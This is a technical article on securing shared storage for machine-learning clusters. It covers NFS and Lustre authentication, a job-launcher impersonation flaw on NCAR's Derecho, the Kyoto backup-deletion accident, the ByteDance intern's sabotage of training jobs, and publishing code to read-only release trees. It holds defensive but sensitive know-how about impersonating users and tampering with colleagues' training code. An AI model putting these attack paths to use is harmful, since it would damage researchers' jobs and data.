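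Kerberos on Lustre authenticates both machines and users. It has four modes: `krb5n`, which only authenticates, `krb5a`, which also protects message headers, and `krb5i` and `krb5p`, which correspond to the NFS modes of the same names. Degremont's team used `krb5n` because the other modes slowed the system too much. In their test, a single client lost no bandwidth on large files. Metadata operations were 5% slower on average, but reading directory attributes was 23% slower. Buisson estimated in 2023 that there was no effect on bandwidth and a 5 to 10% effect on metadata.

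This overhead hardly matters for training data, which jobs read in large pieces. It would matter more for shared code, because starting a Python program involves looking up thousands of small files. The test did not time imports, and it covered one client, not thousands starting together.

Encryption slows a filesystem much more than authentication does. In a 2018 test on Amazon virtual machines, encrypting traffic with a shared key cut read throughput by 81% and write throughput by 53%, according to Mark's post on the Lustre mailing list. The test is old and small, and the machines encrypted in software, so the percentages won't carry over to a modern GPU cluster. But they help explain why sites that authenticate often don't encrypt.

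| Setting | What the server verifies | File contents on the network |
|---|---|---|
| NFS `sys` | Nothing about the user | Unprotected |
| NFS `sys` with mutual TLS | The machine | Encrypted, with changes detected |
| NFS `krb5` | The user | Unprotected |
| NFS `krb5i` | The user | Changes detected |
| NFS `krb5p` | The user | Encrypted, with changes detected |
| Lustre `ska` (shared key) | The machine | Unprotected |
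| Lustre `ski` (shared key) | The machine | Changes detected |
| Lustre `skpi` (shared key) | The machine | Encrypted, with changes detected |
| Lustre `krb5n` | The machine and the user | Simple checksum |
| Lustre `krb5i` | The machine and the user | Changes detected |
| Lustre `krb5p` | The machine and the user | Encrypted, with changes detected |

The checksum under `krb5n` catches accidental damage, but an attacker who alters the data can calculate a new one.

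Kerberos support in Lustre has a history of neglect. Buisson recalled that when developers revived it for version 2.8, the code barely compiled and crashed when anyone enabled it. Degremont's team found that large tickets from one identity system crashed Lustre. Developers have since added regular tests, and Buisson presented version 2.16 as a new revival. A site that wants Kerberos should probably use version 2.16 or later.

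### What one administrator found on Derecho

All these schemes assume that programs on a client run under the correct numeric user ID. In 2024, Ben Matthews, a systems engineer at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), tested that assumption on Derecho, NCAR's HPE Cray EX supercomputer. Derecho has about 2,000 nodes, 82 of which have GPUs. Matthews says he is not a security specialist.

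Matthews (2024), in *Cray EX Security Experiences*, reported that the vendor's job launcher, which starts a parallel program's processes on its nodes, would let one user run commands as another. The attacker could impersonate any user who ran jobs except root. If Amara had been able to do this on the vision cluster, she could have edited Bo's files under Bo's user number. Root squash and nodemap would not have stopped her, because the compute node would have reported the process's user number correctly. Kerberos would have helped only if the process could not access any of Bo's tickets.

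Matthews reported the flaw to HPE on January 16, 2024, and HPE confirmed the next day that the behavior was not intended. A test build arrived on January 18, but it did not run regular jobs. A version that seemed to work followed on January 26, and NCAR put it into production. In April HPE published a notice of the problem without the patch, which was still not public at the end of the month. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-22441* (2024), a June 13 entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, describes an authentication bypass in the same launcher, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. It does not mention Matthews, but the product, flaw and timing match. The first unaffected versions are 1.2.14 and 1.3.3.

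He also found that compute nodes could still connect to the management servers after booting. An ordinary user could read the image the nodes boot from, including any secret keys in it. On systems whose nodes keep their root filesystem on writable NFS storage, the user could also change the nodes' system files. That would give the user root on a compute node and, under AUTH_SYS, the ability to act as any user number on the shared storage. By May, after several months, HPE had made little progress on this report.

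For the launcher, Matthews suggested using a different one, although the alternative he was trying did not yet work fully with Cray's software. His advice on the boot storage was more practical:

- Install secrets after a node has booted, as NCAR does with a script.
- Give the nodes a root filesystem that is read-only or held in memory.
- Block ordinary users' access to the management network once a node is running, over IPv6 as well as IPv4.
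- Configure the NFS server that holds the boot images more strictly.

One person ran these tests on one machine, partly to have something to present at a conference, and they don't show how common such flaws are. But the launcher is a commercial product that other sites use, and Matthews had reported a very similar flaw in an older launcher in 2016. Slurm has had a comparable problem. SUSE's *CVE-2024-48936* describes a mistake that could let an attacker run processes under other users' jobs on systems that used the optional `stepmgr` feature. SchedMD fixed it in version 24.05.4.

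### Root inside a container

Users of Enroot sometimes see that they are root inside a container and conclude that they have root on the compute node. They do not. In Enroot's user namespace, Bo's processes have the number 0, but Linux still treats them as user 1002 everywhere else. This command, run inside the container, shows the translation:

```
$ cat /proc/self/uid_map
         0       1002          1
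```

The line maps a single user, from ID 0 inside the container to ID 1002 outside it. When Bo creates a file in the project tree from this container, the storage server receives 1002, so root squash does not apply. Bo still can't write to files that belong to root or to Amara.

In Kubernetes, user 0 in a pod is also user 0 to the node's kernel and to the storage, unless the cluster uses user namespaces for its pods. Whoever writes the pod specification can also choose another user number with `runAsUser`. If the cluster accepts `runAsUser: 1002` from Amara and mounts the project tree over AUTH_SYS, the pod writes as Bo, even though Amara doesn't have root on any machine. An administrator can prevent this with an admission policy that ties each user or namespace to its own numbers. The Lustre Collective notes that when Lustre clusters separate tenants by container, the isolation depends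 entirely on Kubernetes and container security.

### Questions to ask about a cluster

The answers to the following questions show whether the owner and group in a file listing can be trusted. Any test that writes as another user should use two accounts created for the test.

1. Who has root on a machine that mounts the storage? Count workstations, virtual machines and data-transfer servers as well as compute nodes.

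2. Does the NFS server accept `sys`? On a client, `nfsstat -m` shows the scheme in use. On the server, `exportfs -v` shows what else it would accept, along with any use of `insecure` or `no_root_squash`.

3. Can root on an ordinary compute node become a second test user and create a file in that user's private directory? If so, the server accepts the node's word, whatever the documentation says about root squash.

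4. On Lustre, is nodemap active, and what does the default nodemap allow? These commands, run on the management server, print the settings:

   ```
   lctl get_param nodemap.active
   lctl get_param nodemap.*.admin_nodemap nodemap.*.trusted_nodemap
   ```

5. Can a machine that nobody has registered mount the filesystem? Try it with a spare machine on the same network. Then give that machine a compute node's address while the real node is off. If the mount succeeds, the address alone is enough.

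6. Which directory service supplies the groups, and does the server consult it or use the client's list? Test with an account that belongs to more than 16 groups.

7. Can users choose their own user number in a container? Submit a pod with the second test user's number, and check who owns the files it writes.

8. Do the launcher and scheduler refuse to run commands as someone else? Add the launcher to the audit's record of software versions.

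9. Can a job reach the management network or the boot storage? Run the test from inside an ordinary user's job, because firewalls sometimes stay off after maintenance. Matthews had this trouble while the vendor was installing Derecho.

10. If the site uses Kerberos or shared keys, who can read the tickets and key files on each node, and how soon does a stolen one stop working?

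## What happens when shared code changes during a run

Suppose Bo's job has been training for two days when Amara edits `loss.py`. Whether the edit affects the job depends on when the job next reads the file, even if the storage server has authenticated her. Some programs read their code once, while others keep reading it for as long as they run.

### When programs read their code

Python reads a module the first time a process imports it, then keeps the result in memory and reuses it for later imports in that process. Bo's training processes loaded `trainlib.loss` two days ago, so they keep the old version until they exit.

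However, many training programs import their evaluation code inside a function, so Python reads it only when the first evaluation begins, perhaps hours into the run. If Amara changed both `loss.py` and `evaluate.py` before then, the process would use the old `loss.py` with the new `evaluate.py`. If an error occurred, Python would print lines from the current source file, so the error report could show Amara's new line when the fault is in the old code.

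New processes may read the shared code again during a run. PyTorch programs often load data with helper processes, and by default PyTorch starts new helpers for each pass over the dataset. With the `fork` start method, a helper begins as a copy of its parent, including the modules already in memory. With `spawn`, it starts a new interpreter and imports the code from disk. Python 3.14 changed the default on Linux to `forkserver`, under which helpers usually import the code again too. The data-loading code can therefore change between two passes even if the job never restarts.

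Linux loads parts of a compiled library into memory as a program needs them, so copying a new version over the old file while the program is running can crash it or leave it with pieces of both versions.

Bash reads a script while running it. After each external command finishes, it continues from the byte position it had reached in the file, so anyone who overwrites the script in place changes the commands that have not run yet. Slurm's stored copy protects the batch script from such edits, but not a `launch.sh` that the batch script calls from the project tree.

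The way someone saves the file makes a difference. `cp new.sh launch.sh` writes into the existing file. `mv new.sh launch.sh` puts a different file under the same name, and a bash process that is already running keeps reading the old one. (On NFS, bash may instead stop with a "stale file handle" error if the replacement came from another machine.) A script's author can avoid most of the problem by putting all the commands into a function, because bash has to read a whole function before running it:

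```
main() {
  source /projects/ml-env/bin/activate
  python -m trainlib.train
}
main "$@"; exit
```

This protects only the script itself. Python still reads `trainlib` when it starts.

### The accident at Kyoto University

In December 2021, a backup script accidentally deleted about 34 million research files from Kyoto University's supercomputer storage after the system's supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), replaced the script while it was running.

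The script backed up a large filesystem called `/LARGE0` and used a `find` command to delete log files older than 10 days. In a new version, HPE renamed the variable that told `find` what to delete, to make the script more readable. HPE then overwrote the old version while it was running. According to HPE's letter of apology, which The Stack published in translation, bash reloaded the modified script partway through, "resulting in undefined variables". The `find` command then deleted files in `/LARGE0` instead of old logs.

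The letter does not include the script, but a simplified version with invented names shows how this could happen. Suppose the old version was:

```
logs=/var/log/backup
cd /LARGE0
copy_everything                     <- takes hours
find $logs -mtime +10 -delete
```

The new version uses the name `log_dir` in the first and last lines. Bash has already run the old first line, so it has a value for `logs`. When the copying ends, bash reads the rest of the new version and reaches `find $log_dir -mtime +10 -delete`. Nothing has set `log_dir`, so the directory is missing from the command, and `find` searches the current directory, which is `/LARGE0`. (The new first line is three characters longer, so bash would first try to run `ng`, the end of `copy_everything`. It would report an error and carry on.)

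The deletion lasted from 17:32 on December 14 until 12:43 on December 16, according to Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021). Over those roughly 43 hours, it removed about 220 files a second. The university first feared it had lost nearly 100 TB but later put the loss at about 77 TB. The files belonged to 14 research groups, and those of four groups could not be restored from backups. Every lost file had gone unchanged since 17:32 on December 3, exactly 11 days before the deletion began. This fits a test like `-mtime +10`, which selects files at least 11 days old because `find` counts only complete days.

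Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* shows that `/LARGE0` was the storage being backed up, although The Stack describes it as backup storage. Before the accident, each backup deleted the backup copies of files that had disappeared from the original. When backups resumed on January 31, 2022, the university began keeping those copies for about a week. It also replaced the faulty part of the program with a method that does not delete anything.

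HPE accepted full responsibility. It promised to verify updates before applying them and to retrain its engineers (Mc Gowran, 2022, *Software error causes 34m research files to be lost at Kyoto University*). Testing the new script by itself might not have revealed the fault, because both scripts in the simplified version work correctly when run from start to finish. Installing the new file with `mv` would have prevented bash from running a mixture of the old and new scripts. The line `set -u`, which makes bash stop when it meets an undefined variable, would have prevented the deletion if it had been in force when the run began.

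Signing each version would not have helped either if signatures were checked only at the start, because the run began with one legitimate script and ended with another.

### How soon other machines see an edit

NFS clients keep file contents and attributes, such as size and modification time, in memory to avoid fetching them from the server every time. They usually follow a rule called close-to-open consistency: the client sends a program's changes to the server when the program closes the file, and checks with the server for changes when a program opens it. If Amara's editor closed `loss.py` before Bo's job opened it, Bo's job reads her version.

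The rule covers only opening a file. When a program checks a file's attributes or searches a directory, the client may rely on what it already has in memory. The manual page *nfs(5)* gives these default limits:

| Setting | What the client keeps | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `acregmin` | File attributes, shortest time | 3 seconds |
| `acregmax` | File attributes, longest time | 60 seconds |
| `acdirmin` | Directory attributes, shortest time | 30 seconds |
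| `acdirmax` | Directory attributes, longest time | 60 seconds |

The client starts at the shortest time and extends it while the file or directory stays the same.

These limits affect Python imports. Python checks saved bytecode against the source file's attributes without opening the source. A node that still has the old attributes in memory can therefore load old bytecode for up to a minute after an edit. New files can also take a while to appear, so if Bo adds a module and immediately submits a job, some nodes may not find it.

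Administrators can shorten the limits with the `actimeo` option, but the server then has to answer more requests. Mounts that only provide software sometimes use long limits and the `nocto` option, which turns off the check when a file is opened. Clients of those mounts can keep an old version for longer than the default 60 seconds.

Lustre uses locks instead of time limits. A client needs a lock from the server before it can keep a file's attributes or contents in memory. When Amara's login node writes to `loss.py`, the servers first revoke the other clients' conflicting locks, and those clients discard the data the locks covered. Once her write is complete, any program that reads the file gets the new version, regardless of which node it runs on.

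Lustre therefore removes the minute of uncertainty, but edits, good or bad, also take effect everywhere sooner. Neither filesystem updates a project tree as a unit. If Amara runs `git pull` and Git replaces 30 files one by one, a process that starts partway through can load a mix of old and new modules.

### One job with two versions of a file

The nodes in a large job don't all start at once. Suppose Bo's job uses 90 nodes with eight GPUs each, and one node starts each second. The job has 720 ranks (numbered processes), one for each GPU. Every rank imports `trainlib.loss` as soon as its node starts. At second 40, Amara saves a change to the file.

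On Lustre, the 40 nodes that have already started run the old code and the other 50 run the new code:

| Nodes start | Nodes | Ranks | Version of `loss.py` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 40 | 320 | Old |
| After the edit | 50 | 400 | New |

On NFS, the split between old and new code may not follow the order in which nodes start. Suppose the node that starts at second 70 ran another job that checked `loss.py` at second 30. It may keep the file's attributes in its cache until second 90. If it does, and no other node has saved new bytecode in the meantime, its ranks load the old version, although nodes that started before it are running the new one.

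Suppose Amara's edit raises the weight of one term in the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, from 0.1 to 0.2. In ordinary data-parallel training, each rank calculates a gradient (the direction in which to adjust the model) from its own share of the data, and the job averages the gradients. If the shares are equal, the effective weight is

(320 × 0.1 + 400 × 0.2) / 720 ≈ 0.156

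All ranks receive the same average and make the same adjustment, so their copies of the model still match and nothing fails. But the job trains with a weight that was never in any version of the code. If the job restarts the next day, all 720 ranks will load 0.2, and the results may shift for no apparent reason.

If an edit adds a step in which all ranks exchange data, the 400 ranks running the new code will wait for the other 320 until the job times out. If it changes how each rank updates its copy of the model, the copies can diverge.

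Ranks can compare what they loaded. After a PyTorch job has set up communication between its processes, these lines stop it if the copies of a file differ:

```
import hashlib, torch.distributed as dist
import trainlib.loss as module

with open(module.__file__, "rb") as f:
    digest = hashlib.sha256(f.read()).hexdigest()
digests = [None] * dist.get_world_size()
dist.all_gather_object(digests, digest)
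if len(set(digests)) > 1:
    raise SystemExit("ranks found different versions of loss.py")
```

The test is meant to catch accidental changes. It reads the file just after the import, so it can miss an edit made between the import and the read, or a rank that loaded old bytecode. Anyone who can edit the program can also remove the test from it.

### Why restarts matter more than the launch

A long training job may start hundreds of times. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training, or one about every 3.1 hours on average. Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), a Chinese commentary, quotes the same figures and says the job used 16,384 GPUs. The rate is from one cluster more than two years ago, and newer clusters may be interrupted more or less often.

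If a job like this restarted completely after each interruption and imported its code from a shared tree, it would read that code 420 times, counting the launch. With one process per GPU, that makes about 6.9 million process starts. A check at launch would cover only the first of the 420 readings. (Meta did offer its engineers live shared code, but the paper does not connect these restarts with it.)

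Frequent restarts also make brief changes more dangerous. If interruptions came at random at the Llama 3 rate, the job would load a change left in place for *t* hours with probability 1 − e^(−*t*/3.1). That is about 5% for ten minutes, 28% for one hour and over 99.9% for a day. These figures are rough because real failures tend to cluster. They apply equally to an intruder's edit and a colleague's half-finished one. Correcting the file afterwards doesn't remove the code from processes that have already loaded it.

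Checks at submission often miss these restarts. PyTorch's launcher, `torchrun`, can restart a job's processes after a failure without submitting a new job. Kubernetes can restart a container inside an existing pod without running the admission controller again. Slurm can requeue a job after a node fails and rerun its stored batch script. To protect a job that lasts for weeks, a site has to repeat the check at every process start or freeze the code for the whole run.

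### The ByteDance case

The best-known case of an insider interfering with other people's training jobs happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*). The intern worked on its commercial technology team. According to an internal November notice quoted by Huxiu, he had written and altered code in June and July to attack a research project's training tasks because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources.

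Posts on Chinese social media had described a much larger incident involving over 8,000 GPUs and losses in the tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures "seriously exaggerated" and denied any effect on its commercial projects, online business or large models.

ByteDance sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, Mo and Goh reported for Reuters. It also asked for 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The court awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending on October 13, 2026, according to Ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Bloomberg saw the ruling and reported that the intern also had to forfeit his wages, according to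 an earlier Ifeng article, *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026).

In a podcast in October 2026, the intern admitted using a program to stop or stall another intern's jobs about five times in ten days. He said he was protecting colleagues whose jobs the other intern kept stopping, and that he never touched anyone else's experiments. Former colleagues responded with a public statement, which several of them signed by name, alleging that he interfered with two projects over several months and altered PyTorch code to make the damage look like random faults. Neither ByteDance nor the intern had responded to these new allegations when Ifeng published its article.

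ByteDance's reported statements do not explain how altered code reached the training jobs. The colleagues allege that they found altered code in one machine's Docker environment and mention a backdoor on a shared disk, but neither claim establishes that the code arrived through a shared filesystem. The case is still good evidence that someone with ordinary access to a research team's systems can disrupt colleagues' training for weeks.

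The colleagues' account explains why the cause was hard to find, which is useful whoever was responsible. When only a few machines in a large job showed problems, the team could not tell whether the hardware, data, settings or code was at fault. The faults did not recur reliably, so when training recovered after a change, the team could not be sure the change had fixed anything.

### Telling a code change from other faults

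No single symptom identifies a change in shared code, because each one also has common innocent causes:

| Symptom | How changed code could cause it | Innocent causes | A test that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that begin after a restart | The restarted processes loaded an edited file | A faulty replacement node, a damaged checkpoint, data resumed at the wrong place | Restart from the same checkpoint with the earlier code |
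| Ranks that disagree | Some ranks loaded the file before an edit and others after it | A GPU that miscalculates, different driver versions, a bug in how ranks divide the data | Move the affected ranks to other nodes |
| Results that the recorded commit does not reproduce | The job ran edits that nobody committed | Random seeds, different library versions, GPU operations that add numbers in a varying order | Run the recorded commit twice and compare the two runs |

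The third test measures normal variation between runs. If two runs of the same commit differ from each other as much as they differ from the original, random variation is enough to explain the mismatch. If they agree closely with each other but not with the original, the original probably ran with different code, data or settings.

A recorded commit is weak evidence by itself of which code ran. Programs often save the output of `git rev-parse HEAD`, which identifies the checked-out commit but leaves out uncommitted edits. Saving the output of `git status --porcelain` and `git diff HEAD` at every start, including restarts, would capture most of those edits, but not the contents of untracked files or ignored files such as bytecode.

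An investigator should collect evidence before restarting a suspicious job, because its processes may hold the only remaining copy of the code they loaded. This command lists everything in the project tree that has changed since job 4711 started:

```
find /projects/vision -newerct "$(squeue -h -j 4711 -o %S)" -ls
```

An empty list makes a recent edit in that tree unlikely. However, a deleted file shows up only as a change to its directory, and an edit made while the job was queued doesn't appear. If `torchrun` has restarted the processes during the run, they may have loaded some of the listed files after the change. A long list doesn't prove sabotage, since most entries on an active project will be colleagues' ordinary work.

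## Restricting writes and publishing code

Amara's edit could not have reached Bo's job if Bo had loaded `trainlib` from a directory that Amara couldn't write to. A site can arrange this without cryptography by having people edit code in one set of directories and having jobs run it from a separate release tree. Jobs can read the release tree, but only a controlled publishing process can write to it. The site also has to prevent users from giving others more access to directories than it intended, since one `chmod` can remove this protection.

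### User separation at MIT Lincoln Laboratory

The supercomputing center at MIT Lincoln Laboratory built an unusually thorough system for this. Prout and colleagues considered improving the software and training users to write secure code, but concluded that this was unattainable. Users run prototypes, closed-source programs and large frameworks that the center can't rewrite, and new students arrive every fall. Prout and colleagues also said in a 2024 talk that "if everyone is responsible for something, no one is", so the center decided to enforce separation between users through the system instead.

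The aim is that users can share files only through an approved project group. Four measures work together:

- Root owns every home directory, and the directory's group is a private group that contains only the user. Bo can't open the top level to anyone, and granting the private group access to a file lets nobody else in.
- Each project group has one or more data stewards, usually the project's leaders. They approve every addition and removal, and they answer for the group's files and its members' actions. If the person in charge is a student or postdoc, the faculty advisor is the backup, according to MIT SuperCloud's *Shared Groups*, a help page for users of the center's system.
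- A modified Linux kernel applies a security mask, or smask, of 007, which removes all permissions for people outside a file's owner and group. A umask of 007 does the same for new files, but users can change their umask or run `chmod` afterwards. They can't change the smask, and it applies to `chmod` too, so `chmod 777 launch.sh` produces mode 770.
- Users can grant access through an ACL only within their groups. Bo can't give the speech team access to a file without belonging to that team's group.

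Lustre bypassed the smask because it read the umask directly from a kernel variable. The laboratory wrote a patch that made Lustre call the kernel's standard function instead, and Lustre's developers merged it into version 2.7.0.

Some support staff who are not full administrators have to publish compilers, datasets and AI models for everyone. The `smask_relax` tool gives them a new shell with a mask of 002. In that shell they can let all users read and run a file, but not write to it. The strict mask applies again when they leave the shell.

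On the vision cluster, this design would make `chmod -R 777` much less dangerous, because the command could no longer give outsiders access to the project tree. An intruder with a stolen account could change only files belonging to that user or the user's groups. But all 160 members of vision could still change each other's code, since the design treats a project group as people who have agreed to share. MIT SuperCloud shows users how to protect a file from colleagues with `chmod g-w`, but leaves the decision to each user. Even with that protection, anyone who can write to the directory can replace the file.

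The center advises keeping shared software in group directories, where users load it through environment modules. Prout and colleagues prefer this to containers because they found that users copied and modified containers until old ones accumulated on the filesystem. Shared installations are easier to maintain, but they put more of a team's code where the whole team may be able to write.

The smask also works only on machines with the modified kernel. If a workstation with an ordinary kernel mounts the same storage, its users can set any permissions on their own files. Prout and colleagues report that the design greatly reduced opportunities for accidental leaks, but give no incident counts from before or after.

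### Lighter rules at other sites

Most sites would not want to maintain a modified kernel, and several have chosen simpler rules. Livermore Computing resets directories open to outsiders and requires an exemption form from any project that needs wider access. At the University of Utah, CHPC's *Change in top level home directory permission settings* (2023) announced an hourly script that removes group and world write permission from the top level of each home directory. At NCSA, a computing center in Illinois, *File and Directory Access Control List (ACL)* describes a default umask of 077 and a ban on users changing ACLs on top-level home and project folders. NREL only advises its users, as described earlier.

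| Site | Enforcement | How long a directory can stay too open | Colleagues in the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | Kernel on each machine | Outsiders never gain access | Can write to group directories |
| Utah | Hourly script | About an hour | Lose write access to the top of home directories |
| Livermore | Monitoring and resets | Until the next check | Keep their access, except to home directories |
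| NCSA | Default umask, ban on some ACL changes | No limit, since users may still run `chmod` | Get no access to new files by default |
| NREL | Advice to users | Until someone notices | Unaffected |

None of these rules reduces the number of people who can write to a project's shared code, and some guidance increases it. Illinois Campus Cluster tells research groups to create a common software directory and make it group-writable, so that any member can install programs there.

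Purdue RCAC's *Storage Access Unix Groups* describes a better arrangement, in which one Unix group controls who can read a lab's directory and other groups control who can write to each part of it. The vision group could let all 160 members read its code and give write access to a separate group of six maintainers. Counting the four administrators, the number of people who could change the code would fall from 164 to ten. But a maintainer could still correct a file in place while Bo's job was running, and the job would load the correction at its next restart.

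### Publishing a version

A release tree prevents that because each version gets its own directory, which nobody changes after publication. The vision group could publish `trainlib` as follows:

1. Bo edits and tests the code in a private tree, which is a Git repository in Bo's home directory that nobody else can open.
2. Bo proposes the change, and another person reviews it and merges it into `main`, a branch that nobody can change without a review.
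3. An account named `publisher`, which people don't use for other work, copies the approved commit to a new directory.
4. The same account removes write permission before giving the directory its final name.
5. Bo's job script names that version.

This script covers steps 3 and 4:

```
#!/bin/bash
set -euo pipefail
commit=$1
repo=/srv/publish/vision.git
top=/releases/vision

[[ $commit =~ ^[0-9a-f]{40}$ ]]                          # a full commit hash
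git -C "$repo" merge-base --is-ancestor "$commit" main   # merged after review
tmp=$(mktemp -d "$top/.new.XXXXXX")
git -C "$repo" archive "$commit" | tar -x -C "$tmp"
[ -z "$(find "$tmp" -type l -print -quit)" ]             # no symbolic links
python3 -m compileall -q "$tmp"
chmod -R a=rX "$tmp"
mv -T "$tmp" "$top/$commit"
```

The script stops at the first line that fails. `git archive` takes files from the commit itself, so it leaves out uncommitted edits and stray bytecode. The script refuses symbolic links because a link to Amara's home directory would let her change a published version. It compiles the Python files in advance because jobs can't save bytecode in a tree they can't write to, and thousands of processes would otherwise compile the same modules. This works only if `publisher` has the same Python version as the job. The script gives the directory its final name last, so no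 job can start from a half-copied version.

The directories above the release need the same protection, or members of vision could replace a whole version, as Amara could replace `augment`.

NERSC's *Installing and Sharing Software*, from a US Department of Energy computing center, recommends a similar layout. Each installation goes in a directory named after the program, its version and a build ID, such as a Git hash, and a symbolic link gives it a standard name. According to NERSC, this also avoids problems with the way compute nodes cache read-only files. Long jobs should still use the full directory name.

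With the hash shortened here, Bo's job would start like this:

```
cd /releases/vision/3f9c... && python -m trainlib.train
```

The `cd` matters because a job started from the project tree could still pick up a colleague's `torch.py`.

Some packages must be built, which runs scripts from the repository. `publisher` shouldn't run those scripts, because their authors would then control the account. A job under another account can build the package, and `publisher` can copy the result.

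Old releases have to stay in place until no queued or running job uses them. If a release turns out to be malicious, an administrator can block access to its directory so that restarted jobs can't load it, but someone also has to cancel the jobs that have already loaded it.

### Who holds the account, and how many people approve

The publishing account is only useful if the people who write the code can't use it as they please. If Bo knew its password, Bo could publish code without review.

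NERSC offers accounts that belong to a group instead of a person. According to NERSC's *Collaboration Accounts*, a project's leader decides who can use the account, members log in with a temporary key (valid for about a day in NERSC's example), and logs show who performed each action. This avoids the main problem with a shared password, but anyone with access can still publish any file. The University of Luxembourg doesn't provide such accounts by default and encourages groups to use Unix permissions in shared project directories, according to ULHPC's *Collaboration Accounts*.

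For a release tree, it is probably better to give the `publisher` account to an automated service that can run only the publishing script. Nobody logs in to that account, and the service accepts only commits that reviewers have merged. The people who administer the service and the Git server then count as effective writers, because they could change the script or bypass the review rule.

The number of approvals also matters. *Addressing Reproducibility Challenges in HPC with Continuous Integration*, a 2025 paper about running automated tests on research clusters, describes a system with this kind of gate, where code from GitHub doesn't run at a computing site until a named reviewer approves it. The paper recommends only one reviewer per environment, because the code runs with that reviewer's credentials and nobody else should be able to approve their use. A team can ask for a second approval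 on a release tree, because `publisher` isn't anyone's personal account.

The earlier invented figure, a 1 in 200 chance of theft per account each year, gives a rough idea of what that would gain. The estimate also assumes that an intruder can use all the accounts stolen that year together:

| Rule | Accounts an intruder needs | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in vision can edit the code | Any of 160 | 55% |
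| A maintainer can publish alone | Any of 6 maintainers | 3.0% |
| A maintainer must approve someone else's change | One maintainer and any other member | 1.6% |
| Two maintainers must approve | Two of the 6 maintainers | 0.04% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first step, which cuts the number of accounts from 160 to six. Requiring one maintainer to approve another person's change helps less than it might seem, because in a group of 160 an intruder can often find a second account to act as the author. Requiring two maintainers' approvals reduces the risk much further, but the four administrators can still bypass every rule in the table, and the chance that an intruder will take over one of their accounts is about 2.0% a year. Once two approvals are required, protecting the administrators' accounts would help more than requiring a third.

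A second approval also protects against a careless reviewer or a dishonest maintainer, a benefit the estimate leaves out. It seems worth the trouble for launch scripts and shared environments, which many jobs load, but harder to justify for one project's plotting code.

### Read-only mounts and the machines that can still write

A read-only mount inside a job restricts only that job's writes. Adding `readOnly: true` to the mount in Bo's Kubernetes pod would stop his job from writing to `/projects`, but Amara could still edit `loss.py` on the login node, and Bo's job would read her edit.

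The setting does stop a faulty or hijacked job from changing code that later jobs will load. NERSC applies the same restriction to whole machines. According to NERSC's *Global Common*, the center's filesystem for shared software is read-only on compute nodes, which also lets the nodes cache libraries and start programs faster. Project members can still write to their project's directory from the login nodes, so the software is protected from jobs but not from a colleague or an intruder with a colleague's account.

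The restriction is weaker if the client enforces it, because root on that client can remount the directory without the read-only option. In *Proposal to add a new mount option 'norootwrite'*, a kernel developer worried about a similar weakness, that a machine might leave out a protective option by mistake and then delete users' data. A reply suggested putting the rule in Lustre's nodemap, so that the server would enforce it whatever options the client used.

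For a release tree, every machine that users can reach should have read-only access, and only the publishing machine should be able to write. On a Linux NFS server, one line in the exports file is enough:

```
/srv/releases  pub1.example.org(rw,sec=krb5i)  10.20.0.0/16(ro)
```

The address range covers the login and compute nodes. An intruder with root on a compute node gains nothing by claiming to be `publisher`, because the server refuses every write from that node. An intruder who takes over `pub1`'s address still needs a Kerberos ticket to write from there. The release tree should have its own filesystem on the server. If it shares one with `/srv/projects`, a client that can write to the projects may be able to forge references to files in the releases.

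Lustre 2.17 can do the same through nodemap, which groups clients by network address. Vef and Buisson explain that each nodemap can now have several filesets, and that an administrator can make any of them read-only. Dilger (2026), in *Lustre 2.18 and Beyond*, lists the feature for version 2.17 and later. For a nodemap called `cluster` that holds the login and compute nodes, the commands might be:

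```
lctl nodemap_fileset_add --name cluster --fileset /home
lctl nodemap_fileset_add --name cluster --fileset /projects --alt
lctl nodemap_fileset_add --name cluster --fileset /scratch --alt
lctl nodemap_fileset_add --name cluster --fileset /releases --alt --ro
```

The publishing machine belongs to a different nodemap, with write access to `/releases`. The read-only setting applies to a mount, so if the releases were in `/projects/releases`, a client could mount `/projects` with write access and change them. The default nodemap should refuse mounts (`deny_mount` set to 1), as The Lustre Collective recommends, because a machine in a nodemap without filesets can mount any part of the filesystem.

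The older `readonly_mount` property, which Buisson described in 2024, makes the entire mount read-only for a nodemap's clients. That doesn't suit compute nodes, which have to save checkpoints. Sites without Lustre 2.17 may find it easier to put the release tree on a small NFS server.

GPFS and Gluster have their own versions of the rule. In *Read-only mount option for GPFS version 4.2.3.19*, Jan-Frode Myklebust (2020) suggested moving read-only clients into a separate cluster and granting that cluster read-only access. On Gluster, an administrator can make a whole volume read-only from a server, according to Red Hat's *Configuring a volume to be mounted read-only*. That would also stop `publisher` from writing, so the administrator would have to lift the restriction for each release.

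Whichever system a site uses, it should test the rule as root on an ordinary compute node by freshly mounting the tree with write access and trying to create a file.

### What this costs researchers

Researchers could object that they can't wait for a review each time they change a line of code. Prout and colleagues expect some users to find even their approved groups bureaucratic, but answer that setting up a group teaches people about the rules and licenses that apply to their data and software. That is a fair answer for something a team does once, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who edits code 20 times a day.

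Such a person needs a fast way to run code. Exploratory jobs can run from the user's private tree without review, and only code that other people's jobs will load has to be published. If an exploratory job may restart, its script can first copy the private tree to a new directory, so that every restart loads the same code.

Here is an estimate of the cost with invented figures. Suppose that the copy adds 15 seconds, or 0.25 minutes. Publishing takes 14 minutes of people's time: four for Bo to describe the change, nine for the reviewer to read it, and one to run the script and update the job. If Bo publishes a fraction *p* of all edits, the average added time per edit is

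0.25 × (1 − *p*) + 14 × *p* minutes

| Edits that Bo publishes | Added time per edit | Added time per day, at 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
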